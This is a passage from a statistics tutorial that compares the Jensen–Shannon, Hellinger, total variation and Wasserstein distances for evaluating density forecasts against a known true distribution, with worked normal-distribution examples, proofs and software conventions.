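# Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger, Wasserstein and Energy Distances for Checking Density Forecasts Against a Known Truth

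## Density forecasts and the true distribution they are compared with

A density forecast gives a full probability distribution for an unknown quantity. A point forecast of tomorrow's temperature is a single number, such as 14 degrees. A density forecast gives a probability for every range of temperatures, so a reader can work out the chance of frost as well as the most likely value. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, list hospital planning, electricity supply and flood warning among the fields that depend on such forecasts. Central banks publish them for inflation as fan charts, and banks use them to calculate risk measures such as Value-at-Risk.

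Checking a density forecast is awkward because the forecast is a distribution and the outcome is a single number. If we know the distribution G that the outcome comes from, we can compare the forecast F with G directly. Four measures of the difference are in common use: the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD), the Hellinger distance (HD), the first Wasserstein distance (W1) and the energy distance (ED). All four are zero when F equals G, but they can rank the same two wrong forecasts in opposite orders.

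### A forecast that depends on an input

Kanazawa and Gupta (2022), in *Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network*, generated data from a rule simple enough to serve as an example:

$$y = \exp(\sin(\pi x)) + \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\,0.4^2),\qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Here N(m, s²) is the normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. A forecasting method sees 200 pairs of x and y and must then forecast y at a new x. The true distribution of y at x = 0 is N(1, 0.4²), because exp(0) = 1. It is N(2.72, 0.4²) at x = 0.5 and N(0.37, 0.4²) at x = −0.5. A density forecast in a regression problem is therefore a rule that returns a distribution for each input. A point forecaster would report only the means, 1, 2.72 and 0.37, and omit the standard deviation.

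A distribution can be described by its density, its cumulative distribution function (CDF) or its quantile function. For the correct forecast at x = 0, the density f is a bell curve centred on 1. Areas under this curve are probabilities, but its height is not a probability and can exceed 1. The peak is 0.997 here and would be 1.99 with half as much noise. The CDF, F(y), is the probability that the outcome is at most y, which is the area under the density to the left of y. At y = 1.4 it is 0.84. The CDF rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest where the density is highest. The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF, so it takes a probability and returns the value of y below which that much of the probability lies. It returns 0.34 for 0.05 and 1.66 for 0.95, and these two values bound a 90% prediction interval.

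A forecasting method does not always supply the function needed to compute a given distance. *MF-GLaM* (Giannoukou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds forecasts from a four-parameter family of distributions defined by its quantile function. The CDF of that family has, in general, no closed formula, so finding the density at a given y requires solving an equation numerically. Other methods, including Kanazawa and Gupta's neural network, produce only random draws, from which the user must estimate the needed function.

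A "true distribution" also has to be defined relative to a set of inputs. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes forecasting as a game in which nature picks a distribution G, the forecaster picks F, and the outcome is drawn at random from G. In the paper's simulation, nature first draws a number μ from N(0, 1), which can be thought of as a summary of today's weather, and then sets G = N(μ, 1). One forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Over many days the outcomes do have that distribution, but the forecast differs from G every day. When μ = 1.5, for example, it is centered too low and is too wide. If μ had been unavailable to everyone, the same forecast would have been perfect. The true distribution therefore means the distribution of the outcome given the same inputs that the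 forecast had. A comparison that gives the true distribution extra inputs penalizes the forecaster for missing information as well as for error.

### Why the truth is usually out of reach

With real data, G is unknown and each input has only one observed outcome. Suppose the forecast is N(1, 0.4²) and the outcome is 1.7. If the forecast is right, a value at least that high has a probability of 4%. One outcome is not enough to tell whether the forecast was poor or the day was unusual. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, wrote that the true density is "never observed, even after the fact", and added that in economic series it may change its form from one period to the next. *MIRA* (2026), a method for scoring conditional distributions, also assumes that the user has a single draw from the truth at each input, but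 can draw from the candidate model as often as needed.

Pooling the outcomes at nearby inputs is of limited help because the true distribution changes with the input. In the regression example, the mean of y is 0.73 at x = −0.1 and 1.36 at x = 0.1. These means differ by more than the standard deviation of the noise, so pooling the outcomes between those inputs gives a wider distribution than any of the true ones. Narrower windows fix this but leave hardly any data in each. Proper scoring rules, which compute a penalty from the forecast and the one outcome that occurred, avoid part of the difficulty by averaging over many forecasts, but they do not give the distance between F and G at any particular input.

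### Where the truth is available

The cleanest case is a synthetic data generator, because its formula gives G without error. The forecasting method is given only the data. Diebold and colleagues tried their evaluation method this way, on a simulated series of 8,000 values that resembles financial returns, before they turned to real stock returns. Such a test lacks realism, and the choice of generator can bias the result. For example, normal noise favours any method that assumes normal noise.

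Rerunning a stochastic simulator many times from the same state also gives an estimate of G. Many simulators in engineering, epidemiology and finance are stochastic: their output varies even at fixed inputs, because some influences, such as the microstructure of a material, are not among the inputs. Each repeated run, or replication, is a fresh draw from G. *A spectral surrogate model for stochastic simulators computed from trajectory samples* (Giannoukou and colleagues, 2022) tests an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in for a simulator, at 1,000 inputs with 10,000 replications at each. Those ten million runs per test are feasible for a toy function but not for a simulator that takes an hour per run. Even with 10,000 replications, the estimated CDF has a standard error of half a percentage point at the median. The G being estimated is also the simulator's own output distribution, which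 may differ from the distribution in nature.

Finally, the true distribution can be calculated exactly for some problems. Suppose a random process generates a sequence of symbols, and its hidden parameters come from a known prior distribution. Bayes' theorem then gives the probabilities of the next symbol given the symbols so far. The forecast is a list of probabilities instead of a density, but the logic is the same. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses small inference tasks of this kind to compare trained transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, with exact Bayesian answers. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes a similar comparison with two reference distributions, one from a predictor that knows the hidden parameters and one from a Bayesian predictor that has to infer them from the sequence. A transformer's shortfall against the first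 predictor includes error that no forecaster could avoid without knowing the parameters. When the test sequences come from the same prior as the training sequences, its shortfall against the Bayesian predictor is entirely avoidable error.

### Putting a number on the difference

A measure of forecast error has to compare the whole distributions F and G, not just a summary of each. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, as a quick diagnostic, but points out that different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, N(0, 1) and N(5, 1) have equal entropy but different means.

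Diebold and colleagues showed that no ranking of wrong forecasts suits every user, so no distance can either. Suppose the true distribution G is N(0, 1). A wide forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and an off-centre forecast has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. A user whose decisions depend only on the mean does better with the wide forecast. A user whose decisions depend on the average of y² does better with the off-centre forecast, which puts that average at 2, while the wide forecast puts it at 4 and the true value is 1. (The original gives the wide forecast as N(0, 2). The argument holds if 2 is the standard deviation, but if it is the variance, the second user is indifferent.) The two users agree only that a forecast equal to G is at least as good as any other. Choosing a distance therefore means choosing which errors weigh most.

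A divergence is a non-negative number that compares two distributions and is zero when they are the same. A metric is a divergence that is zero only when the distributions are the same, has the same value in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from F to G is never greater than the distance from F to a third distribution plus the distance from that distribution to G. This inequality is useful when simulator replications give only an approximate truth G′. The distance from F to G′ then differs from the distance from F to G by at most the distance between G and G′. Without the triangle inequality, this bound is not guaranteed, even when the error in the reference distribution is small.

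The best-known divergence is not a metric. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a forecast with density f from a truth with density g is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,F) = \int g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true distribution G, of the log density under G minus the log density under the forecast F. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. In bits, it is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode outcomes from G with a code designed for F. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, note that it keeps its value under any invertible change of variable, so it is the same whether temperatures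 are in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The KL divergence can be infinite because it uses the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the forecast density f. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecast is uniform between −3 and 3. About 0.27% of the true probability lies outside that range, where f is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite however good the forecast is elsewhere. It can also be infinite when f is positive everywhere. If the truth is a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance, the KL divergence is infinite for every normal forecast.

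With the uniform distribution as the truth and N(0, 1) as the forecast, the divergence is instead 0.63 nats. The asymmetry also appears in less extreme cases. From a truth of N(0, 1) to a forecast of N(0, 2²) the divergence is 0.32 nats, and with the roles reversed it is 0.81, because a forecast that is too narrow underestimates the density in the tails by a much larger factor than a forecast that is too wide underestimates it in the center. The divergence also violates the triangle inequality. Between two normals with standard deviation 1, it is half the squared difference of their means in nats, so the divergence from mean 0 to mean 2 is 2, while the divergences from mean 0 to mean 1 and from mean 1 to mean 2 add up to only 1.

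All four distances are finite in ordinary cases, but they compare distributions in two ways. JSD and HD compare densities point by point. They compute a contribution from f(x) and g(x) at each x and add up the contributions, ignoring how far one x is from another. W1 and ED, for a quantity on a line, compare CDFs. Because a CDF accumulates probability from the left, misplaced probability opens a gap between the two curves that runs from where the probability is to where it should be, so W1 and ED reflect how far it is misplaced. *VERaiPHY*, a statistics primer for physicists (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), makes the same contrast between measures built on density ratios and the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the geometry of the space. Econometricians had divided along similar lines earlier. Diks and colleagues cite one group that compared forecasts by the integrated squared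 difference from the true density and another that used the mean squared difference from the true CDF.

### Three wrong forecasts

A fixed set of examples makes the distances easier to compare. Let the truth be N(0, 1), which can be viewed as the regression problem at a single input, rescaled. The shifted forecast, N(0.5, 1), has the right shape but is centered too high. The too-wide forecast, N(0, 1.5²), is centered correctly but underconfident. The stray-mass forecast is a mixture of 99% N(0, 1) and 1% N(20, 1), as might come from a method that is nearly perfect but occasionally returns nonsense.

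| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Its central 90% interval | Chance that the outcome falls inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, N(0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 90% |
| Shifted, N(0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.14 to 2.14 | 85.8% |
| Too-wide, N(0, 1.5²) | 0 | 1.5 | −2.47 to 2.47 | 98.6% |
| Stray-mass, 99% N(0, 1) and 1% N(20, 1) | 0.2 | 2.23 | −1.64 to 1.75 | 90.9% |

In the two-panel picture, the shifted forecast is the true density and CDF moved half a unit to the right. The too-wide forecast has a lower peak than the true density, 0.27 against 0.40, and is higher than it beyond about 1.2 on either side of zero. Its CDF crosses the true CDF at zero. The stray-mass forecast is almost identical to the true distribution near zero, but its density has a second bump at 20 that is only 0.004 high. Its CDF stays level at 0.99 from about 4 to about 16 before rising to 1. This forecast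 is the best of the three when judged by the 90% interval but the worst when judged by the standard deviation. Its 99.5% quantile is 20, while the true value is 2.58.

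## The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances, computed from densities

The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances avoid the infinite values and the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon distance keeps the logarithm but replaces the density in the denominator with the average of the two densities, which is always at least half the density in the numerator. The Hellinger distance drops the logarithm and compares the square roots of the densities. Kanazawa and Gupta use both distances to check forecasts against a known true density.

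### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

Toss a fair coin, then draw from F if it lands heads and from G if it lands tails. The value obtained has the distribution M, the equal mixture of F and G, with density m(x) = (f(x) + g(x))/2. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from F to M and one from G to M:

$$\mathrm{JS}(F,G)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,M).$$

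Swapping F and G does not change this value. *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) introduced a class of such measures that, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, do not require each distribution to cover the outcomes of the other.

The divergence is finite because the mixture cannot be small where either density is large. Written out with base-2 logarithms, the first term is

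$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F\,\|\,M)=\int f(x)\,\log_2\frac{2f(x)}{f(x)+g(x)}\,dx.$$

Since f + g is at least f, the fraction is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most 1. The integral is therefore at most the integral of f, which is 1. The same argument applies to the second term, so the average of the two lies between 0 and 1 bit. It equals 1 only if f and g are never both positive. The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) is the square root of this average and has the same range.

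The uniform forecast between −3 and 3 has an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from a truth of N(0, 1), but its JS divergence is only 0.157 bits, which gives a JSD of 0.396. Outcomes outside that range contribute 0.0013 bits, so nearly all of the JS divergence comes from the forecast's flat shape.

The divergence also measures how much one draw reveals, on average, about which of the two distributions it came from. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a documentation page for the Python information theory package dit, illustrates this with two urns of coloured balls. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball and shows only its colour. The JS divergence is the average information, in bits, that the colour gives about which urn was picked.

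For densities, the corresponding step is Bayes' theorem. After seeing x, the probability that the draw came from F is

$$u(x)=\frac{f(x)}{f(x)+g(x)}.$$

Before seeing a draw from M, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether it came from F or G. After seeing it, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a coin with probability u, which is h(u) = −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂(1 − u). The draw therefore provides 1 − h(u) bits of information, and the JS divergence is the average of 1 − h(u(x)) over draws from M. For example, let F be the shifted forecast N(0.5, 1) and G the truth N(0, 1). A draw of x = 2 has density 0.130 under the forecast and 0.054 under the truth, so u is 0.71 and the draw provides 0.126 bits. A draw of x = 0.25, halfway between the two means, provides no information because the two densities are equal there.

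No closed formula gives the average, even for two normal distributions, as Nielsen and Okamura (2022), in *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family*, point out. The calculation for two normals with equal spread does reduce to a single integral. If their means are Δ standard deviations apart and Z is a standard normal variable, then

$$\mathrm{JS}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{2}{1+\exp(\Delta Z-\Delta^2/2)}\right].$$

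For Δ = 0.5, numerical integration gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0437 bits, and its square root is a JSD of 0.209. In nats the divergence is 0.0303, about a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.125 between the same two distributions. This ratio is typical of small errors, because the mixture lies roughly halfway between F and G and the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the square of the separation.

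### Why the square root is needed

The JS divergence violates the triangle inequality. For example, suppose three forecasts give an event probabilities of 0, ½ and 1. The divergence between the two extreme forecasts is 1 bit, but the divergence from each of them to the middle forecast is 0.311 bits, which adds up to only 0.623. Taking square roots fixes this. The two smaller distances become 0.558 each, and their sum, 1.116, exceeds the direct distance of 1.

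Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a bounded metric based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence and gave it a Bayesian interpretation. Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of powers of the Jensen–Shannon divergence*, found parts of earlier arguments sketchy and gives a detailed proof that the square root of the divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. The proof first establishes the inequality for three non-negative numbers, the values of the three distributions' densities at a single point. It then extends the result to whole distributions with Minkowski's inequality, which is the triangle inequality for square roots of integrated squares.

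Okamura also proves that no power of the JS divergence above ½ satisfies the triangle inequality. For two nearby distributions, the divergence grows as the square of the difference between them, so doubling the difference multiplies the divergence by about 4 and its α-th power by about 4^α. The triangle inequality requires the value for the full step to be at most the sum of the values for its two halves, so 4^α must be at most 2, which means α is at most ½.

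### The Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the densities:

$$\mathrm{HD}(F,G)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\left(\sqrt{f(x)}-\sqrt{g(x)}\right)^2dx}.$$

Expanding the square gives ½∫f + ½∫g − ∫√(fg). Each of the first two terms is ½, so

$$\mathrm{HD}^2=1-\int\sqrt{f(x)\,g(x)}\,dx.$$

The integral on the right, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, measures overlap. It cannot be negative, so HD is at most 1. The coefficient is zero only when no outcome has positive density under both distributions. It is also at most 1, because the left-hand side is an integral of squares and cannot be negative.

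Geometry gives a quick proof that HD is a metric. The function √f behaves like a vector whose squared length is ∫f = 1, so every distribution corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. HD is the straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2. Straight-line distances satisfy the triangle inequality in any number of dimensions, so HD does too. Two distributions that don't overlap correspond to perpendicular vectors.

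For two normals the overlap has a formula. Suppose both have standard deviation 1 and their means are 0 and Δ. Completing the square shows that √(fg) is a normal density centred at Δ/2 and multiplied by exp(−Δ²/8), so the overlap is exp(−Δ²/8). With Δ = 0.5 it is 0.9692. HD² is then 0.0308 and HD is 0.175. When the means are μ₁ and μ₂ and the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the same method gives

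$$\mathrm{HD}^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right).$$

The too-wide forecast, N(0, 1.5²), has an overlap of √(3/3.25) = 0.961 with the truth and an HD of 0.198.

HD has no interpretation as direct as the urn experiment, but the overlap is useful when several outcomes are available. If the outcomes are independent, their joint densities are products, so the overlap over several days is the product of the daily overlaps. If the shifted forecast and the truth also stay the same from day to day, their overlap over n days is 0.9692 to the power n, which falls below one half after 23 days. A few weeks of outcomes therefore begin to separate two distributions that a single outcome hardly separates.

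HD² is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) includes a proof, which uses the Bhattacharyya distance, defined as minus the logarithm of the overlap. This distance is at least HD², because minus the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is at least one minus the number. It is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). A forecast with a divergence of 0.02 nats from the truth therefore has an HD of at most 0.1. HD gives no upper bound on the divergence, since the uniform forecast above has an HD of only 0.342 and an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence.

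### Conventions that change the reported number

The jensenshannon function in the Python library SciPy returns the distance, with the square root already taken. It uses natural logarithms unless the user sets the base to 2, so its default maximum is √(ln 2) ≈ 0.833. Two forecasts that share no outcomes with the truth therefore score 0.833 instead of 1. The shifted forecast scores 0.174 by default, which is easy to mistake for its HD of 0.175. Dividing the default value by 0.833 converts it to base 2.

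The package dit returns the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, without taking the square root. Its documentation gives 0.5 for a fair choice between red and blue compared with a fair choice between blue and green. For the same pair, SciPy returns 0.589 by default and 0.707 with base 2.

Most of the confusion about the Hellinger distance comes from the factor ½. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, leave it out, so their distance runs from 0 to √2 and is √2 times HD. Nielsen and Okamura mix the two conventions in one paper. Their table of definitions omits the ½ from the squared Hellinger divergence, but their formula for normals with equal covariance, 1 − exp(−Δ²/8), is correct only with it. Similarly, *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015), by Igal Sason and Sergio Verdú, defines the JS divergence as the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler terms instead of their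 average, which doubles the value.

| Quantity | Used by | Value for the shifted forecast | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSD, base-2 logarithms | Kanazawa and Gupta | 0.209 | 1 |
| JSD, natural logarithms | SciPy, by default | 0.174 | 0.833 |
| JS divergence in bits, no root | dit | 0.044 | 1 |
| HD, with the factor ½ | Kanazawa and Gupta; Grosso and colleagues | 0.175 | 1 |
| Hellinger distance without the ½ | Gibbs and Su | 0.248 | 1.414 |
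| HD², under the name Hellinger divergence | *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* | 0.031 | 1 |

SciPy's function takes arrays of probabilities, not densities, and rescales each array to sum to 1. On an evenly spaced grid a user can pass the density values directly, because the rescaling removes the grid spacing. On an uneven grid the user must first multiply each density by the width of its cell. The rescaling also hides any probability that falls outside the grid. For example, the stray-mass forecast has a JSD of 0.071, but a grid from −4 to 4 misses its bump at 20, so the function scales the remaining 99% up to 100% and returns a distance of almost exactly zero. The simplest safeguard is to sum density times cell width for each distribution before calling the function, and check that both totals are very close to 1.

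### How closely the two distances agree

HD², like the JS divergence, is an average over draws from M of a function of the posterior probability u. Its integrand, ½(√f − √g)², equals m(x)(1 − 2√(u(1 − u))). The two distances therefore differ only in how much weight they give to a draw with a given u.

| Probability u that the draw came from F | Contribution to the JS divergence, 1 − h(u), in bits | Contribution to HD², 1 − 2√(u(1 − u)) | Ratio |
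|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.443 (limit) |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 1.438 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.134 | 1.408 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.400 | 1.327 |
| 0.99 | 0.919 | 0.801 | 1.148 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio never leaves the range from 1 to 1.443, which is 1/ln 2. In nats this becomes

$$\ln 2\cdot \mathrm{HD}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{JS}\;\le\;\mathrm{HD}^2.$$

*GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves the inequality and credits it to Sason and Verdú. The proof writes the quotient of the two integrands as a function of the density ratio t = f/g. Repeated differentiation shows that this quotient rises from ln 2 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, then falls back towards ln 2 as t → ∞. The inequality therefore holds at every x, so it also holds after integration.

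With base-2 logarithms, JSD is between 1 and 1.201 times HD. The ratio for the shifted forecast is 1.19, near the upper end, because no plausible draw is strong evidence of whether it came from the forecast or the truth. The stray-mass forecast is at the lower end, with HD and JSD both 0.071, because nearly all of the difference comes from draws near 20, which only the forecast can produce.

This small disagreement can change a ranking. Suppose a third method puts 7% of its probability near 20 and is otherwise perfect. Its HD is 0.189, worse than the shifted forecast's 0.175, but its JSD is 0.190, better than the shifted forecast's 0.209. The rankings can differ only when the two forecasts' HDs are within about 20% of each other, so reporting both HD and JSD adds little information.

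When the densities are close everywhere, HD² and the JS divergence in nats are nearly equal, because both approach one eighth of ∫(f − g)²/g, the chi-squared distance between the distributions. Endres and Schindelin note that the square root of a chi-squared distance approximates their metric in this case.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) is easier to translate into ordinary probabilities. It is half the integral of |f − g|, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that F and G give to the same event. The shifted forecast has a higher density than the truth for every x above 0.25, so the two differ most on the event that the outcome exceeds 0.25. The forecast gives this event a probability of 59.9%, and the truth gives it 40.1%. Their TV is 0.197.

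TV also measures how well someone could guess which distribution a single draw came from. The best rule is to pick the distribution with the higher density at x, which is right with probability ½(1 + TV), or 59.9% for the shifted forecast. In terms of u, each draw contributes |2u − 1| to TV. This is at least 1 − h(u), so the JS divergence in bits cannot exceed TV, as Okamura notes. Lin's original work also connected the divergence to TV and to the probability of misclassifying a draw.

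Gibbs and Su give bounds that link TV to the Hellinger distance. With the factor ½ restored, they read

$$\mathrm{HD}^2\le \mathrm{TV}\le \sqrt2\,\mathrm{HD}.$$

The lower bound holds because TV is one minus the integral of min(f, g), and min(f, g) is never greater than √(fg). The upper bound follows from factoring |f − g| into |√f − √g|(√f + √g) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If HD is 0.1, the forecast probability of any event is therefore within about 14 percentage points of the true probability.

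A similar guarantee for JSD follows from Pinsker's inequality, which says that TV is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. The mixture M is at a TV of exactly half TV(F, G) from both F and G. Applying the inequality to the divergences of F and G from M shows that TV(F, G) is at most 1.18 times the base-2 JSD. A JSD of 0.1 therefore limits the error in any event's probability to 12 points. These bounds are worst cases, and actual errors can be much smaller. The stray-mass forecast has an HD and a JSD of 0.071, but its probability for any event is off by at most 1 point.

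Errors in averages are harder to bound. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) includes the result that two densities close in TV or Hellinger distance also give close expected values. The size of the quantity being averaged matters here. For a function φ of the outcome, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_F[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_G[\varphi]\right|\le 2\,\mathrm{HD}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_F[\varphi^2]+\mathbb{E}_G[\varphi^2]}.$$

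The mean of the stray-mass forecast is wrong by 0.2, within the bound of 0.35. If the stray 1% were centred at 2,000, HD would still be 0.071, but the mean would be wrong by 20. The bound would grow too, because the forecast's average of φ² would be far larger. A small HD therefore does not guarantee a small error in the mean when outcomes have no upper limit.

### Units, overlap and how far apart outcomes are

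Changing the units of the outcome leaves both distances unchanged, as it does the Kullback–Leibler divergence. New units divide both densities by the same factor, so the ratio f/g at each outcome and the probability of each interval stay the same. Nielsen and Okamura state this for shifts and rescalings of all f-divergences, the family of measures built from the density ratio that includes the JS divergence, HD² and TV. In one dimension, the same argument covers any smooth increasing transformation. For example, if a method forecasts the logarithm of rainfall as N(0.5, 1) and the true distribution is N(0, 1), its HD is 0.175. The corresponding forecast of rainfall itself has a median of 1.65, while the true median is 1, and its HD is also 0.175.

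This property makes it reasonable to average either distance over inputs with very different noise levels. In the regression example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, a forecast with the right spread whose mean is off by 0.2 has an HD of 0.175. At an input where the noise had a standard deviation of 40, an error of 20 in the mean would give the same HD. But a user whose losses are proportional to the size of the error would want the larger error to count more.

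These measures all rank normal forecasts with the correct spread in the same order. Nielsen and Okamura show that the divergences they study increase with the difference between the means, measured in standard deviations. For vector outcomes with equal covariance matrices, the divergences increase with the Mahalanobis distance between the means, which adjusts for the spread and correlation of the components. Such forecasts can therefore be ranked by JS divergence even though it has no closed-form formula.

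The rate of increase slows as the overlap disappears. The values below are for a forecast N(Δ, 1) and a truth of N(0, 1).

| Error in the mean, Δ | HD | JSD | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.209 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.930 | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 80 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Doubling a small error in the mean roughly doubles both distances. But a modeller who improves a forecast from Δ = 80 to Δ = 8 would see no change in either distance to three decimal places, although the first forecast is ten times as far from the truth. Grosso and colleagues note that Wasserstein distances remain informative even when the forecast and true densities don't overlap.

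HD, JSD and TV also saturate at 1 when a forecast puts all its probability on single points and the truth is continuous, because the two don't overlap. This happens with a forecast of "exactly 14 degrees", and even with 10,000 draws from the true distribution if each draw counts as a point with probability 1/10,000. Gibbs and Su describe this limitation for TV, which stays at 1 however closely a discrete distribution follows a continuous one. A user must therefore smooth the draws with a kernel estimate or group them in a histogram before calculating HD or JSD.

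Both distances compare the densities at one x at a time, so moving the stray 1% from 20 to 10 or to 2,000 leaves HD and JSD at 0.071. This is an advantage when an absurd draw matters equally wherever it falls, but not for a flood forecast, where an error of ten metres in the water level is far more serious than an error of ten centimetres.

Writing total variation (TV) as a transport cost shows that it ignores how far apart values are. If each draw from F is paired with a draw from G so that the two values coincide as often as possible, TV is the probability that they differ. Every mismatch has cost 1, whatever its size. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* gives this formula alongside the one for the Wasserstein distance, in which the cost of a mismatch depends on the distance between the two values.

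## The first Wasserstein distance, computed from cumulative distribution functions

The first Wasserstein distance (W1) charges for a mismatch between forecast and truth according to how far apart the two values are. Picture the forecast density as a heap of sand and the true density as a hole with the same volume but a different shape. Moving some of the sand costs the amount moved times the distance it travels, and W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan that fills the hole. In symbols, a plan is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X on its own has distribution F and Y on its own has distribution G, and

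$$W_1(F,G)=\min_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|X-Y|.$$

This definition needs no densities. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) point out in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* that it works equally well for smooth distributions and for sets of draws. It also works when the forecast is a single value. If the forecast is "exactly 14 degrees", the only transport plan pairs 14 with every possible outcome, so W1 is the average distance of the outcome from 14. With a truth of N(14, 2²), W1 is 1.6 degrees for this forecast and 6.0 degrees for a forecast of "exactly 20 degrees", while the Hellinger distance is 1 for both.

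The distance has several names because people arrived at it separately. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) credits Kantorovich with a distance based on Monge's transportation problem, Gini and Dall'Aglio with the one-dimensional formulas, and Vasershtein with the paper that led to the usual English name. Computer scientists often call it the earth mover's distance. Engineers call it the area validation metric, which *Model validation and predictive capability for the thermal challenge problem* (Oberkampf, Ginzburg and Ferson, 2008) proposed for comparing model output with measurements. This name describes the calculation well, because in one dimension W1 is the area between two CDF curves.

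### From moving probability to the area between two CDFs

The forecast has probability F(x) to the left of a point x and the truth has G(x), so any plan that turns one into the other must move at least |F(x) − G(x)| of probability across x. For example, for the shifted forecast, N(0.5, 1), and a truth of N(0, 1), the forecast has 40.1% of its probability to the left of 0.25 and the truth has 59.9%, so at least 19.7% must move from right to left.

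Probability that moves from a to b crosses every point between them, an interval of length |a − b|. The total distance moved under a transport plan, weighted by probability, is therefore the integral over x of the amount of probability that crosses x. At least |F(x) − G(x)| must cross each point x, so this total is at least the integral of |F(x) − G(x)|.

One plan costs exactly that much. Draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and pair the forecast's U-quantile, F⁻¹(U), with the truth's U-quantile, G⁻¹(U). This sends the median to the median and the 90% quantile to the 90% quantile. A pair crosses x from left to right only if U is at most F(x) and greater than G(x). That can happen only where F(x) exceeds G(x), and its probability is then F(x) − G(x). Where G(x) is the larger, all the movement goes the other way. No probability passes a point in one direction while other probability passes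 it in the opposite direction, so the plan reaches the lower bound:

$$W_1(F,G)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|F(x)-G(x)|\,dx.$$

The cost of the same plan is also the average distance between paired quantiles, which gives a second formula:

$$W_1(F,G)=\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\right|du.$$

Both integrals equal the area between the two CDFs, which the CDF formula divides into vertical strips and the quantile formula into horizontal ones. The CDF formula also shows that W1 is a metric when both means are finite. It is symmetric, it is zero only when the CDFs agree, and the triangle inequality holds at each x and so holds for the integral.

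Wu's proof follows these steps. SciPy's documentation instead cites Ramdas and colleagues, whose appendix proves the quantile formula by swapping destinations. If a plan sends the smaller of two values to the larger of two destinations, swapping the destinations cannot raise the cost. They say the swap always lowers the cost, which is not true of W1. For example, sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 costs 4, as does sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. The optimal plan may therefore not be unique, but the minimum cost is unaffected. For the CDF formula, *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) credits a 1974 proof by Vallender.

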